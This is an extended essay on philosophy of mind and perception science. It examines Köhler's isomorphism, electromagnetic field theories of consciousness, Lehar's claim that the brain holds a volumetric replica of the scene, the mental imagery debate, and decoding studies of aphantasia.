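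Köhler's account of figural after-effects makes his reply harder to accept. He held that looking at a faint outline for a minute changes the conductivity of the cortex enough to displace what people see. If the currents are that sensitive to the state of the tissue, he cannot easily claim that metal and mica in the same tissue are harmless. He could answer that looking at a contour alters the tissue that the next contour will use, whereas a plate may be somewhere less important, but the implants were spread through the visual cortex, and the cats had to recognise the shapes wherever they fell on it.

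A better defence is that the animals' choices showed that they could distinguish the shapes, not how the shapes looked to them. A distorted triangle might still look different from a distorted square, so an animal could go on choosing correctly even if its vision was badly warped. Morgan and colleagues described this distinction between judgements of difference and judgements of appearance. Sperry's use of very similar shapes weakens the defence, because a small irregular distortion should be enough to make the animals confuse them. The plates were also at fixed places in the cortex, so each eye movement would have distorted the same triangle differently, and the cats would have had to treat all the resulting shapes as one. It is much simpler to suppose that the plates did not distort what the cats saw.

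The experiments therefore count heavily against Köhler's mechanism, though they do not exclude currents too small or too local for the implants to disturb. The look of the three white points could not provide this kind of evidence, because one point could look as if it is between two others whether the mechanism is Köhler's currents or a network of connected neurons. The two theories do make different predictions about a cat with mica in its visual cortex.

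### Electromagnetic theories since Köhler

Several researchers still hold that the substrate of experience is an electromagnetic field in the brain. The fields they propose differ from Köhler's currents, and not all of these researchers think the field has the shape of what someone experiences.

Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposes that experiences are identical with certain spatial patterns in the electromagnetic field. She accepts that Lashley and Sperry disproved Köhler's currents, and bases her theory on local field potentials, the small voltages that electrodes pick up in the fluid around neurons. These voltages arise mostly at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. When many synapses near the surface of the cortex are active together, positive ions flow into the long, parallel branches of pyramidal neurons and leave the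 fluid outside negative. Positive ions flow out lower down, near the cell bodies, and make the fluid there positive.

Most of the cortex has six layers of cells. Layer 4 contains very few pyramidal cell bodies, and most of its cells have branches pointing in all directions, so their electrical effects should largely cancel out. Pockett's proposed conscious field therefore has a negative layer at the top and two positive layers below, separated by a neutral layer. She regards this structure as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

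The pattern's three dimensions are those of the cortex, which is between 1 and 4.5 millimetres thick in people, and it is not a copy of the experienced scene. The direction from the negative layer to the positive ones runs inwards from the surface of the cortex and is unrelated to the distance from an observer to a desk. The same arrangement of charged layers would be present whether someone saw the desk, heard a door close or felt an ache. Pockett suggests that differences in the thickness of the layers distinguish one sense from another, and that variations along the cortex, on a scale of 1 to 3 millimetres, distinguish experiences within a sense. In vision, these variations might follow the retinotopic map, but Pockett does not claim that they reproduce the shape of an object, and the proposal does not require the field for a straight edge to be straight.

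Pockett argues that people are not conscious of initiating their own movements, and notes that the motor areas of the cortex lack a layer 4. From these points, rather than from the form of experience, she infers that the neutral layer may be what conscious fields have in common. She draws seven predictions from the hypothesis and counts four as already confirmed, including the prediction that areas without the six-layered structure do not produce experience. To support it, she cites a study in which Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated patients' brains during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made the patients feel an intention to move, or even believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the motor and premotor areas made them move without knowing it.

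That result fits the theory, but it is weaker support than a new prediction would be, because the theory started from the assumption that activity in motor areas is unconscious. Other confirmed predictions concern feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. For instance, a magnetic pulse over V1 can abolish the experience of motion if it arrives 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, when signals have reached later areas and begun to return. Theories that identify experience with the activity of neurons can also require feedback, so this evidence does not favour the field theory over them.

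Pockett's untested predictions would distinguish the two better. The experience should disappear if an experimenter cancelled the brain's own field by imposing one with exactly the opposite pattern, or removed the field by any procedure that left the synapses working. An experience that survived either would refute the theory. In 2012 Pockett knew of nobody who had looked for the layered pattern by recording at a series of depths in the cortex of a waking mammal. Lashley's foil may be more relevant to her theory than she allows, since gold touching the cortex should reduce voltage differences along the surface beneath it. Polarisation would protect her field less than Köhler's, because metal in salty fluid passes changing currents more easily than steady ones.

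The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden keeps more of Köhler's idea. In his theory, many separate neurons hold the information about a scene, and the brain's electromagnetic field unites it in one physical thing. McFadden distinguishes symbols, which need decoding, from information that preserves part of the structure of what it represents. He argued in 2013 that conscious meaning must be of the second kind, and that only a field could carry it. His field should therefore share some structure with the experienced object, though it need not be a scale model of the scene.

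The main experimental support for McFadden's theory concerns a different question, whether fields affect neurons at all. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick applied electric fields about as weak as the brain's own to slices of ferret visual cortex and found that the fields altered the rhythm of the cells' activity. A field that influences neurons could affect what a person does or says. Pockett, by contrast, holds that the fields in her theory fade within a few millimetres and do not directly cause behaviour. Even if a field influences neurons, it need not be conscious, and an experiment on a slice of cortex cannot show whether the field has the structure of an experience.

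Ward and Guevara (2022), in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, place the conscious field in the thalamus, most likely in its dorsomedial nucleus, which receives signals from nearly all of the cortex. Worden also places his proposed wave in the thalamus, but he rejects an electromagnetic one. Ward and Guevara propose that the field emulates, in coarse form, the information in the light that reaches the eyes. On their account, the visual system keeps the neighbourhood relations of the retina while it analyses the image, and the thalamus recreates the result as a field. The field therefore corresponds to the light in information structure, but they do not specify whether it also has the geometrical shape of the scene. Their account of vision deals with the flat pattern on the retina and sets aside how the third dimension is reconstructed, so it does not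 yet explain the depth of experienced space.

Their evidence comes mainly from injuries. Karen Ann Quinlan remained unresponsive for 11 years after her heart and breathing stopped, and her autopsy found a largely intact cortex but severe damage to the thalamus. Patients who lose 30 per cent or more of the neurons in the dorsomedial nucleus of the thalamus are always in this unresponsive state. Such cases suggest that the thalamus matters for consciousness, but an injury that kills neurons also removes the field they generate, so these cases cannot show whether the neurons or the field is the substrate.

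Ward and Guevara give two reasons for preferring the field. The first is that the positions and movements of charges completely determine the field, so all the information in the charges is also in the field. But this means the field explains spatial form no better than the charges do. If the field has the right relations among its parts, those relations must be recoverable from the neurons and the fluid around them, so a defender of neurons can point to the same structure. The experience of a straight edge is then equally probable on both views.

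The second reason is that fields from nearby sources add together almost instantly, whereas neurons need time to exchange signals. Köhler, however, wanted the processes for different parts of a figure to influence one another until they settled into a stable whole. Adding fields together does not achieve this, because each field contributes exactly what it would have contributed alone. Ward and Guevara acknowledge that they have no quantitative account of how the thalamic field excludes the many other fields in the brain, and that it is difficult to say what special property makes this field conscious.

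### What the experiments refuted

Lashley and Sperry tested the claim that steady currents spreading through the visual cortex give visual experience its shape, and their results make that claim hard to defend. The results do not refute Köhler's principle that experienced order has a counterpart in the brain, because the principle does not require currents. Köhler added them because they seemed to him the physical system best able to satisfy it. Lehar rejected the currents but kept the principle in a later revival of Gestalt ideas.

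Sperry's cats also kept most of their neurons and most of the fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex through the white matter. If one process is functionally between two others because signals pass through it on their way from one to the other, a plate of mica beside the cells need not change that relation.

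## Lehar's claim that the brain holds a model extended in space

Steven Lehar, a vision researcher in Boston, drew a bolder conclusion from Köhler's principle than Köhler had. Lehar's 2003 article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes other researchers' commentaries on its main papers along with the author's reply. In it he argues that perception builds a miniature replica of the surroundings inside the head:

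1. Experience presents solid objects in a spatial void. A desk, for instance, extends away from the observer, with empty space in front of it.
2. Experience takes place in the brain.
3. So the brain contains an explicit volumetric representation, which gives a state to every point in a volume, including the empty points.

Lehar defends the second step by tracing the causes of vision. Light from the desk reaches the eyes, and nerves carry signals to the brain. He finds it incredible that anyone could experience the desk itself, "as if bypassing the chain of sensory processing". He also accepts the strange consequence that the whole visible room is inside the observer's head, so that the observer's real skull lies beyond the farthest thing in view.

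The third step needs a principle linking percepts to neural representations. Lehar (1998) had already proposed, in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of the subjective perceptual experience*, that a neural representation cannot have fewer dimensions than the percept it gives rise to. Whether this implies that the brain holds a model extended in space depends on what counts as a dimension of a representation.

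### The Gestalt bubble

Lehar calls his proposal the Gestalt bubble model. It consists of a block of elements whose combined states make up the experienced scene. As Dresp, in *Double, double, toil and trouble*, summarises it, an element can be in one of four kinds of state:

- transparent, for empty space
- opaque coplanar, for part of a smooth surface
- opaque orthogonal, for a corner
- opaque occlusion, for the edge of a surface

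The model has to produce this pattern from a flat image. A line in the image gives the direction of an edge but not its distance, since a short edge nearby and a longer one farther off can produce the same line. The model therefore starts with candidate edges at every depth along the lines of sight. Each element then influences its neighbours. An element in the coplanar state pushes others in the same plane towards the same state and tilt, so a patch of surface grows outwards. Where two surfaces meet at a right angle, the elements along the join tend to form a corner. All the elements adjust at once until the pattern is stable, for instance as a flat desktop with a panel below its front edge. Lehar compares this to a soap bubble, which becomes round through many small forces acting together, although no part of the film contains a plan of a sphere.

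A finite block also has to include the horizon. Lehar compresses distance more and more towards the edges of the model, so that even very remote things fit inside it. In his drawing of a straight road, the two sides meet at one point ahead of the observer and at another behind, so they must bow outwards in between. David Booth objects that nobody looks both ways along a road at once, so no experience could reveal the bowed shape.

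Lehar says his method stays "safely on the subjective side of the mind/brain barrier". The model describes what a percept contains and how it might form, but doesn't specify what its elements are physically. The physiologist William MacKay thinks the elements could be neurons that respond to particular arrangements of surfaces, somewhere between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects.

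Stephen Grossberg, whose neural models Lehar had criticised for neglecting depth, replied that his group had already simulated many three-dimensional percepts. These included transparency, slanted and curved surfaces, and the reversals of the Necker cube, a line drawing whose front and back faces seem to change places. The simulations used circuits based on known layers of cells in V1 and the neighbouring area V2. If neurons in a folded sheet of cortex can encode the same description of a desk as a solid block of elements could, the desk's solid appearance is not evidence that the brain uses such a block.

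### Representing volume without having volume

The philosopher Dan Lloyd thinks Lehar's inference is invalid whatever the brain is made of. Lehar wrote that the spatial look of the world is direct evidence for a spatial representation in the brain. Lloyd replaces "spatial" with "colored" in that sentence and gets a plainly bad argument with the same form. The coffee at Lloyd's elbow looks brown and feels hot, but nobody would conclude that the brain state by which he is conscious of it is brown or hot.

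Colour is also a closer parallel. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so one can arrange them in a three-dimensional solid with similar colours close together. This solid describes how colours are related, but no one expects to find an object of that shape in the brain.

Lloyd's other example is virtual worlds on the Web, which preserve the relations in a spatial scene but store them in a non-spatial code such as VRML. A VRML file is a string of text that might describe a desktop as a box with a certain width, height, depth and location. A program can calculate from this how the desk would look from any side. The content is a solid desk in a room, but no part of the vehicle, the stored text, is shaped like a desk.

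Someone might answer that this file is too economical to be what Lehar has in mind, because it does not list the empty points. But even a complete block of elements can have a vehicle of a different shape. Take a cube with 100 elements along each side, a million in all, and number the positions x, y and z from 0 to 99. A computer can store the state of every element in a single row, at the address

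a = x + 100y + 10,000z.

Each address corresponds to exactly one position in the cube, so the row keeps all the information in the cube. Two elements that touch in depth are 10,000 places apart in the row, but a program can let the element at address a interact with its nearest neighbours in the cube, at a ± 1, a ± 100 and a ± 10,000. (Elements on the faces of the cube have fewer neighbours.) Surfaces would grow and settle as they would in a solid block. Neurons with the same pattern of connections could do this wherever they lay in the cortex, and their influences on one another would meet Köhler's requirement for a functional order.

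In 1992 Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne made a parallel point about time. The phrase "B after A" mentions B first but represents A as the earlier event. They argued that the brain, too, can represent A as coming before B without representing A first. They applied this to a variant of the moving-light illusion in which the two flashes have different colours. People see one spot move across and change colour on the way, although the brain has no information about the second colour until the second flash. If brain events must follow the experienced order, the whole experience has to be delayed until that flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne saw no need for the delay, because the brain can represent the colour change as happening before the second flash even if it does so afterwards.

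Lloyd's objection does not rule out a three-dimensional model in the brain. Some representations share properties with what they represent, as a flat map of a flat field does, and the brain could use one of this kind. But researchers would have to examine the brain to find out, because a desk would look just as solid if the brain encoded the scene without such a model.

### Analytic isomorphism

Lehar's 1998 commentary responded to Pessoa and colleagues, who had rejected a general form of his requirement that year. They argued against analytic isomorphism, the view that explaining an experience requires a neural substrate with a matching structure. This view is a rule about what counts as an explanation. An experiment cannot easily overturn it, because a researcher who found no matching stage would have to keep looking.

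Pessoa and colleagues treat the match as an open question in each case. They accept filling-in for brightness, but they do not infer that the spreading activity is where the experience happens, or that all other experiences must involve something similar. They recommend abandoning the idea of a bridge locus.

Pessoa and colleagues' other reason is that a person, rather than any group of neurons, sees the desk and uses sight to walk round it or put a cup on it. They therefore think we should work out what someone perceives by considering the whole person dealing with their surroundings, and should not expect the result to also describe one stage of processing. Similarly, an engineer can say that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without implying that any part of the thermostat is at 20 degrees.

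Lehar can fairly ask in return how people see depth if nothing in their brains carries information about it. Pessoa and colleagues can answer without giving up their position. They accept that the brain must do something different when a desk looks deep than when it looks flat, but they object to requiring that the brain's structure match the structure of the experience.

### How much Lehar's reply rescues

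In his reply, *Alternative paradigmatic hypotheses cannot be fairly evaluated* (2004), Lehar accuses his critics of stating their own assumptions as fact while dismissing his as absurd. He argues that an idea that seems incredible may still be true, especially if the alternatives are at least as incredible.

Lehar's view implies that a person's real skull lies beyond the sky they perceive. Velmans (2003), in *Is the world in the brain, or the brain in the world?*, reverses this picture, placing the brain within the perceived world and the skull where it seems to be. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch thinks Lehar has taken a metaphor literally. A graphics chip can hold a panoramic image, and the location of its circuits does not determine how to interpret that image. But if Lehar is right that experience is a physical process in the brain, the strange location this gives the skull does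 not disprove his view.

Lloyd makes a different objection. He argues that the replica does not follow from Lehar's premises, which one can accept without finding the replica incredible. A scene stored as text is a counterexample, whatever one thinks of current neuroscience.

Lehar also needs to explain why space should differ from colour, since, as Axel Randrup points out, he says that the quality of red is not identical with any physical variable in the brain. The most promising answer is that spatial form consists of relations such as distance and direction, which a physical process can have, whereas redness does not seem to consist of relations. That would justify looking for the relations in the brain, but not in its physical shape, since a code can preserve them as well.

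Much of the dispute depends on what "dimension" means. The cube stored as a row has one dimension in its physical layout but three in its information, because each address stands for a value of x, y and z. If Lehar's principle concerns information, it is plausible and the row satisfies it, but if it concerns physical layout, the row is a counterexample.

Lehar's wording allows the milder reading. He infers an "explicit volumetric spatial representation" in the brain, but describes it as "at least functionally isomorphic" with spatial experience, and he says that Gestalt theory requires only a functional match. His critics disagree about the history. Dresp thinks Lehar went beyond the functional correspondence of the early Gestalt psychologists, while Riccardo Luccio maintains that Köhler always meant a correspondence of structure. Whichever of them is right, a brain could match spatial experience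 functionally without containing a volume, since it would only have to behave as if it did.

So the reply does not refute the weaker conclusion that the brain must have information about depth in some form it can use. That conclusion excludes a theory in which neurons register only the directions of things, which hardly any neuroscientist holds. It does not favour a field, a wave or a block of tissue over an ordinary network.

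Lehar could recover the stronger conclusion with an extra principle, such as Worden's later claim that encoded information cannot be experienced. He might also appeal to his view that all matter has a primitive form of consciousness. If experience is what a physical process is like from within, perhaps we experience the shape of the process directly. But the cortex is folded and divided between two hemispheres, while experienced space is not, so he would still have to say which physical shape we experience and why. The philosopher Antti Revonsuo, who agrees with much of Lehar's method, adds that anaesthesia is hard to understand if all matter is conscious. An anaesthetised brain would still have some primitive experience, yet anaesthesia appears to remove all experience.

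### How much of the volume experience contains

The brain could encode depth without encoding a state for every point in the scene. The vision scientist Niall McLoughlin suggests that it might instead list objects with their locations and store nothing for the space between them. A box-shaped desktop would take 24 numbers, three coordinates for each of its eight corners, compared with a million states in the cube. The brain could still work out from the list whether anything stands between the desk and the door.

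McLoughlin also asks why the brain has so many visual areas with their own maps if a single bubble is enough. He cites a patient who could not tell visual forms apart or recognise her family by sight, but had near-normal colour vision and could identify shapes by touch. Her case suggests that different parts of the brain handle different attributes of a scene. The case is weaker evidence against a bubble that forms later from their combined results, because damage to a process that supplies the bubble with shapes could have the same effect.

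Lloyd reports that his own experience is much less complete than Lehar's model. He is aware of surfaces, edges and distances where he attends, but elsewhere only of an indefinite spatiality. Because detail appears whenever he turns his attention to something, it could seem to have been there all along. The failures to notice changes described earlier fit this account but do not prove it.

Lloyd then asks how many dimensions experience requires. Someone who sees a red circle and a green square does not confuse them with a green circle and a red square. The philosopher Austen Clark argues that the brain can keep track of such pairings only by assigning each colour and shape to a place. Lloyd accepts this but notes that a position along a single line would be enough, and he proposes that the line is time. Experience would then be a sequence of glimpses, and the sense of how the body has moved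 would join them into a space. A sequence could therefore explain some of what Lehar uses a volume to explain, though a complete account would also have to explain why a single glimpse of a desk already seems to have depth.

The psychologist Julian Hochberg offers experimental evidence against the idea that a perceived scene settles as a whole. He describes a drawing of a cube in which one part shows clearly which face is in front and another part is ambiguous. The cube looks stable while people attend to the clear part, but it soon begins to reverse when they attend to the ambiguous part, although the whole figure is still in view. The reversal also affects how the cube seems to move, so if the drawing turns clockwise, people attending to the ambiguous part can see it turn anticlockwise.

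In a model where every element influences the rest, the clear part should fix the depth of the whole cube. Lehar could weaken the influence of elements far from the focus of attention, but this would bring his model closer to Hochberg's alternative, in which what someone sees depends on which part of the scene they examine.

### Experienced space outside the head

Direct realists reject Lehar's second step. They hold that when we see a desk, we are aware of the desk itself, not an inner copy. On their view, the space we experience is the space of the room, and the desk looks solid because of its own shape. The brain makes this awareness possible, much as a telescope lets us see Jupiter's moons without containing any moons.

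Lehar objects that this would place perceptual processing outside the body. Charles Fox, defending the direct view of the psychologist James Gibson, says that this objection misrepresents Gibson's view. Gibson thought that animals are sensitive to the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer, such as a surface that will bear their weight, without computing them from an image. Fox cites cells in area MST of the monkey brain that respond to the flowing patterns of light produced by movement through a scene. But Grossberg cites the activity of cells in the same area as a success for neural models that do compute, so the existence of the cells fits either view.

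Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë developed another alternative in 2001. On their sensorimotor theory, people see by exploring the world with a practical grasp of how their sensory signals change when they move. For example, the signals from a straight edge stay much the same as the eyes move along it but change sharply as the eyes move across it. This difference does not depend on how the brain arranges its cells, so even a distorted and divided map in V1 could support the perception of a straight line.

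On this theory, the brain also does not need to store a replica of everything in view. O'Regan had proposed in 1992 that perceivers use the world as "a continuously available external memory", looking again whenever they need a detail. If so, the richness of experienced space comes from ready access to the room. The brain still has to register the effects of eye movements, but the physical basis of an experience may also include the moving body and the desk.

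Dreams are the best evidence for Lehar's claim. Revonsuo argues that a sleeping brain creates a convincing world around a dreamed body, even though it is largely cut off from the senses and from movement. A dreamer can see a desk with their eyes shut and no desk there to examine. Sensorimotor theorists reply that dreams are unstable, as one would expect without a real scene to hold their details steady. That may explain how dreams differ from waking life, but in making this reply the theorists concede that some spatial experience occurs without the scene.

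Direct realists can accept this but deny that waking perception is the same kind of experience. To cover all experience, Lehar's second step therefore needs the assumption that dreaming and seeing have the same sort of substrate. This is plausible, since dreamers often cannot tell the two apart, but it is an assumption about mechanism that experience does not reveal to be true.

Donald Hoffman raises an objection that applies even if Lehar is right about both dreams and waking. If people are aware only of an inner replica, then so are the scientists who measure rooms and examine brains. They cannot compare the replica with an unperceived original, so they need other support for the theory that it resembles the world. Hoffman thinks evolution would more likely give each species a useful interface, which need not resemble the world any more than an icon on a screen resembles the circuits behind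 it. An accurate code would guide a hand to the desk as well as a replica would, so Lehar could not settle the matter by replying that a replica explains why people act so successfully. A dreamed desk, too, can look solid whether the sleeping brain contains a volume or a row of encoded positions.

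## Mental images and the format in which the brain stores them

Most people can picture a desk when there isn't one in front of them. The imagined desk seems to have a left and a right side, and attention seems to move across it. In the 1970s psychologists began to time such movements, and some inferred that the brain stores images in a picture-like format. A format is the way a representation carries its content. For example, a map and a list of coordinates can describe the same field in different formats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most laypeople and experts probably still accept some kind of picture theory, although many philosophers and psychologists have argued against it.

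### Turning objects and scanning maps

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object in different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that no single feature would reveal the answer. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

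When the two objects had the same orientation, a correct "same" response took about one second. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate of this imagined rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second.

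In some pairs, the second drawing was the first one rotated on the page. In others, it showed the object rotated in depth about a vertical axis, which changed the shape of its outline. Participants were no slower with these pairs, so their response times depended on how far the solid object would have to turn, not on how much the flat drawing would have to change.

In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) looked for a similar effect of distance. Eleven students memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven places on it. They then pictured the map, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If the second place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. The 21 pairs of places were all different distances apart, and average response time rose with distance (r = .97).

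Another experiment tested whether people were only working through a list that has more entries between places that are farther apart. Students pictured three letters on a line and scanned from one end to a target letter, passing zero, one or two others. Scanning longer distances took more time even when there were no letters in between.

In a third experiment, students imagined faces at different sizes and glanced from the mouth up to the eyes. With the smallest images, each extra 2.54 centimetres between mouth and eyes on the original drawing added 109 milliseconds to the time this took. The full-size images were supposed to be twice as long as the smallest, so the same change should have added about 218 milliseconds. It added less, and Kosslyn and colleagues could fit the times only by supposing that people had compromised between doubling the image's length and doubling its area.

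The map results fit the equation

T = a + d/v,

where T is the response time, d is the distance on the map, v is the speed of scanning, and a is the time for everything else, such as hearing the word and pressing the button. Kosslyn and colleagues inferred that images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning that distances in an image are present in the same way as in the perception of a picture. In a footnote they denied that images have a literal size. Kosslyn later explained that the space of an image need not be physical and could be like an array in a computer, as when a program stores a cube of elements in a single row.

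### What the response times measure

In *Mental imagery*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002) argues that the times have a simpler explanation, because people asked to imagine something try to simulate what they would see if it really happened. They know that a speck takes longer to fly farther, so they make longer imagined flights take more time. Someone who is asked to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz* and finishes in ten seconds has not done what they were asked. Pylyshyn calls this knowledge tacit, because people can use it without being able to state it.

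On this account the same equation holds, but d is a distance the person knows about and v is a speed the person imagines. Nothing in the brain has to be longer when the distance is longer. A straight line on the graph is about equally likely under both theories, so it hardly favours one over the other.

Changing the task should help separate the two explanations. If the effect of distance on response times comes from the medium that holds the image, it should persist however people understand the task. If it comes from their knowledge, it should disappear when the task gives them no reason to simulate a journey. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with lights on it, where one light went out when another was switched on. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights.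 In a second experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, then on another, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. Distance again had no effect on response times.

A defender of picture theory can reply that these people did not scan their images. In 1978, Kosslyn and colleagues had already found that the correlation between distance and time fell to .09 when students only had to decide quickly whether a second place was on the map, without having to consult the image, and concluded that distance matters only when people use the image. That is reasonable, since someone who finds a town in an atlas index does not cross the map to reach it. But if every result without a distance effect counts as a case without scanning, no such result can ever count against the theory. The compass task is harder to dismiss, because it requires the spatial relation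 between the two places.

Kosslyn had better evidence from a group who zoomed in on the first place until the rest of the island no longer fitted in the image. They had to "see" the second place before responding, but the instructions did not mention scanning or a speck. The correlation was still .89. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that the speed at which people scan images correlates highly with the speed at which they scan things in view. This suggests that imagery and perception share a process, although people could also use their experience of looking at real scenes to time an imagined scan.

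Some psychologists worried instead that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Nobody in the map experiment had guessed the hypothesis, but Pylyshyn's explanation requires only that they knew longer distances take longer to travel.

Mental rotation is harder for Pylyshyn to explain. In 1981 Pylyshyn argued that instructions could change the rotation effect as well as the scanning effect, but by 2002 he thought that people's beliefs probably could not alter it. He attributed it instead to limits on how much the brain can compute at once. Suppose the brain stores an object as a list of coordinates and can recalculate them only for a small turn δ, which takes time c. A turn through an angle θ needs θ/δ steps, so

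T = a + cθ/δ.

Response time would also increase linearly with the angle of rotation if the brain updated the represented orientation in equal steps. Steps of 6 degrees that each took a tenth of a second would give Shepard and Metzler's rate of 60 degrees per second, although nothing in the brain would turn.

Some evidence suggests that people do not rotate a whole image at once. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter recorded eye movements during mental rotation tasks and found that people look back and forth between the two figures, comparing particular features. Pylyshyn found that the apparent speed of rotation depends on how complex the figure is, which would be odd if people were rotating a rigid picture. His account is weakest where it assumes a limit on the size of each step. A computer can rotate a list of coordinates through any angle in one calculation, so Pylyshyn needs an independent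 reason to think that the brain cannot.

Kosslyn's computer array has a similar weakness. Anything that moves across a real surface has to pass through the places in between, but a program can go directly from any cell of an array to any other. The array predicts longer scanning times for longer distances only if someone adds a rule that scanning must go cell by cell, and then the rule explains the times. A real surface in the brain would explain why scanning follows this rule.

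### The map in V1

V1 is a physical surface that maps the visual field, so activity there during imagery seemed likely to settle whether mental images are stored as pictures or only as descriptions. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002), replying to Pylyshyn, called knowledge of the brain crucial to the debate. Their best evidence was a 1995 study in which Kosslyn's group measured blood flow in the brain while people imagined objects at different sizes. Smaller images produced more activity at the back of the visual cortex, and larger ones produced more activity farther forward. The same happens when people see small and large objects, because the back of V1 represents the centre of gaze and areas farther forward represent the edges of the visual field. Kosslyn's group concluded that imagery involves picture-like representations and not only descriptions.

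Pylyshyn objects that the study showed only that large and small images activate different places in the cortex, not that the activity had the shape of the imagined object or that a longer distance in the image took up a longer stretch of cortex. He also points out that most imaging studies had found activity only in later visual areas.

Even if activity on the surface of the primary visual cortex (V1) formed a perfect outline of a desk, it would show only that the brain was using those cells, not that it was using their layout. Pylyshyn (2003) notes that picture theories also need the visual system to interpret the pattern. The cells that receive signals from V1 respond according to which V1 cells are firing and how strong their connections to those cells are. Rearranging the cells of V1 while preserving every connection and the timing of every signal would destroy the map, but the rest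 of the brain would receive exactly the same input.

To show that the layout matters, researchers would need an effect that depends on distance across the cortex itself. Image scanning is an obvious test, because V1 gives so much of its surface to the centre of gaze. If scanning moved activity across V1 at a steady speed, response times should rise steeply with distance at first and then level off. The times in the map experiment rose in nearly a straight line, though a correlation of .97 allows some curvature. Kosslyn could suppose that activity moves more slowly where the cortical map is more compressed, but the speed would then have to match distances in the imagined scene, so distance across the cortex would no longer explain the times.

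Other evidence makes it doubtful that mental images work like pictures at all. Peter Slezak asked people to memorise shapes that look like something else when turned 90 degrees. None of them could recognise the new object by turning the shape in imagination, although they saw it at once when they drew the shape from memory and turned the paper. Mary Peterson found that some people can reinterpret parts of an imagined figure, so images are not completely fixed. But the reversals people make most easily when looking at a drawing were rare in imagery.

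The scanning and rotation effects also occur in people blind from birth. They probably imagine how the objects would feel, so the effects do not depend on visual images. A straight line on the graph is evidence that people are using spatial information, which they could have acquired by sight or touch.

### People who report no images

People with aphantasia cannot form visual images at will, or form only very faint ones. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, puts them at 1 to 4 per cent of the population. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire that asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate how vivid each image is.

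If people solved Shepard and Metzler's task by inspecting an experienced picture, those with aphantasia should do badly at it. Phillips describes a 2022 study in which Zoë Pounder and colleagues found that people with aphantasia were as accurate as others and that their response times varied with the angle in the same way, though those who reported no imagery at all were slower. So the relation between response time and angle that Shepard and Metzler discovered does not require the kind of image most people describe.

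Physical measurements suggest that people with aphantasia lack ordinary mental images, rather than having them and describing them differently. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright, but the pupils of people with aphantasia do not. Another test shows a different pattern to each eye, so that people see first one and then the other. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it first, but it has no such effect on people with aphantasia.

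In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery (numbers from Matson 2025, *Mind blindness decoded*) while they looked at coloured striped patterns or tried to imagine them. The researchers then trained an algorithm to tell from activity in V1 which pattern someone was trying to imagine. This decoding worked equally well in both groups, although the people with aphantasia reported little or no image.

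Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the signal in V1 is "pictorial" even in aphantasia (*People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring*). Decoding cannot establish that the signal is pictorial, because an algorithm can use any reliable difference between two states, whatever their format. Phillips cites a study in which researchers decoded from early visual cortex which kind of sound blindfolded people were hearing, and this result does not show that those people had pictures of the sounds.

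The details of the result are also evidence against an ordinary picture in V1. In people with typical imagery, activity was stronger in the hemisphere opposite the imagined pattern, as it is in vision. In people with aphantasia, it was stronger on the same side, whereas a picture on the usual retinotopic map would be in the opposite hemisphere. An algorithm trained on activity from seeing the patterns could identify what people with typical imagery were imagining, but it failed for people with aphantasia. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, conclude that the activity should not count as unconscious imagery, because it does not resemble activity in perception.

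This result gives defenders of picture theory some support, since the people who experienced images were also the ones whose V1 activity resembled perception. But that would also happen if seeing and imagining shared a code that was not pictorial. The resemblance may also occur without an image. *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025) found that decoders trained on perception did work on the imagery of people with aphantasia, and warned against inferring experience from what a decoder can recover. The conflict with Chang's result remains unresolved. *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* (Dolan, 2025) notes that Chang's group was small and that the researchers did not track eye movements in the scanner.

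The information in V1 may still be useful to people who experience no image. Weber and colleagues (2024, *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*) asked people to remember a visual pattern for a few seconds. The researchers could reconstruct the pattern from early visual cortex equally well in strong and weak imagers, including people with aphantasia. In both groups, the quality of the information closely matched the precision of their memory. This is some evidence that the brain uses the information, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses the arrangement of the cells that carry it.

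Given these findings, decoding an imagined pattern from V1 does not show that the person sees it in the mind's eye, and seeing nothing in the mind's eye does not show that V1 contains no information about the pattern. Because people can solve the rotation task without a vivid picture, the feeling of turning a picture is also weak evidence that the brain turns one.

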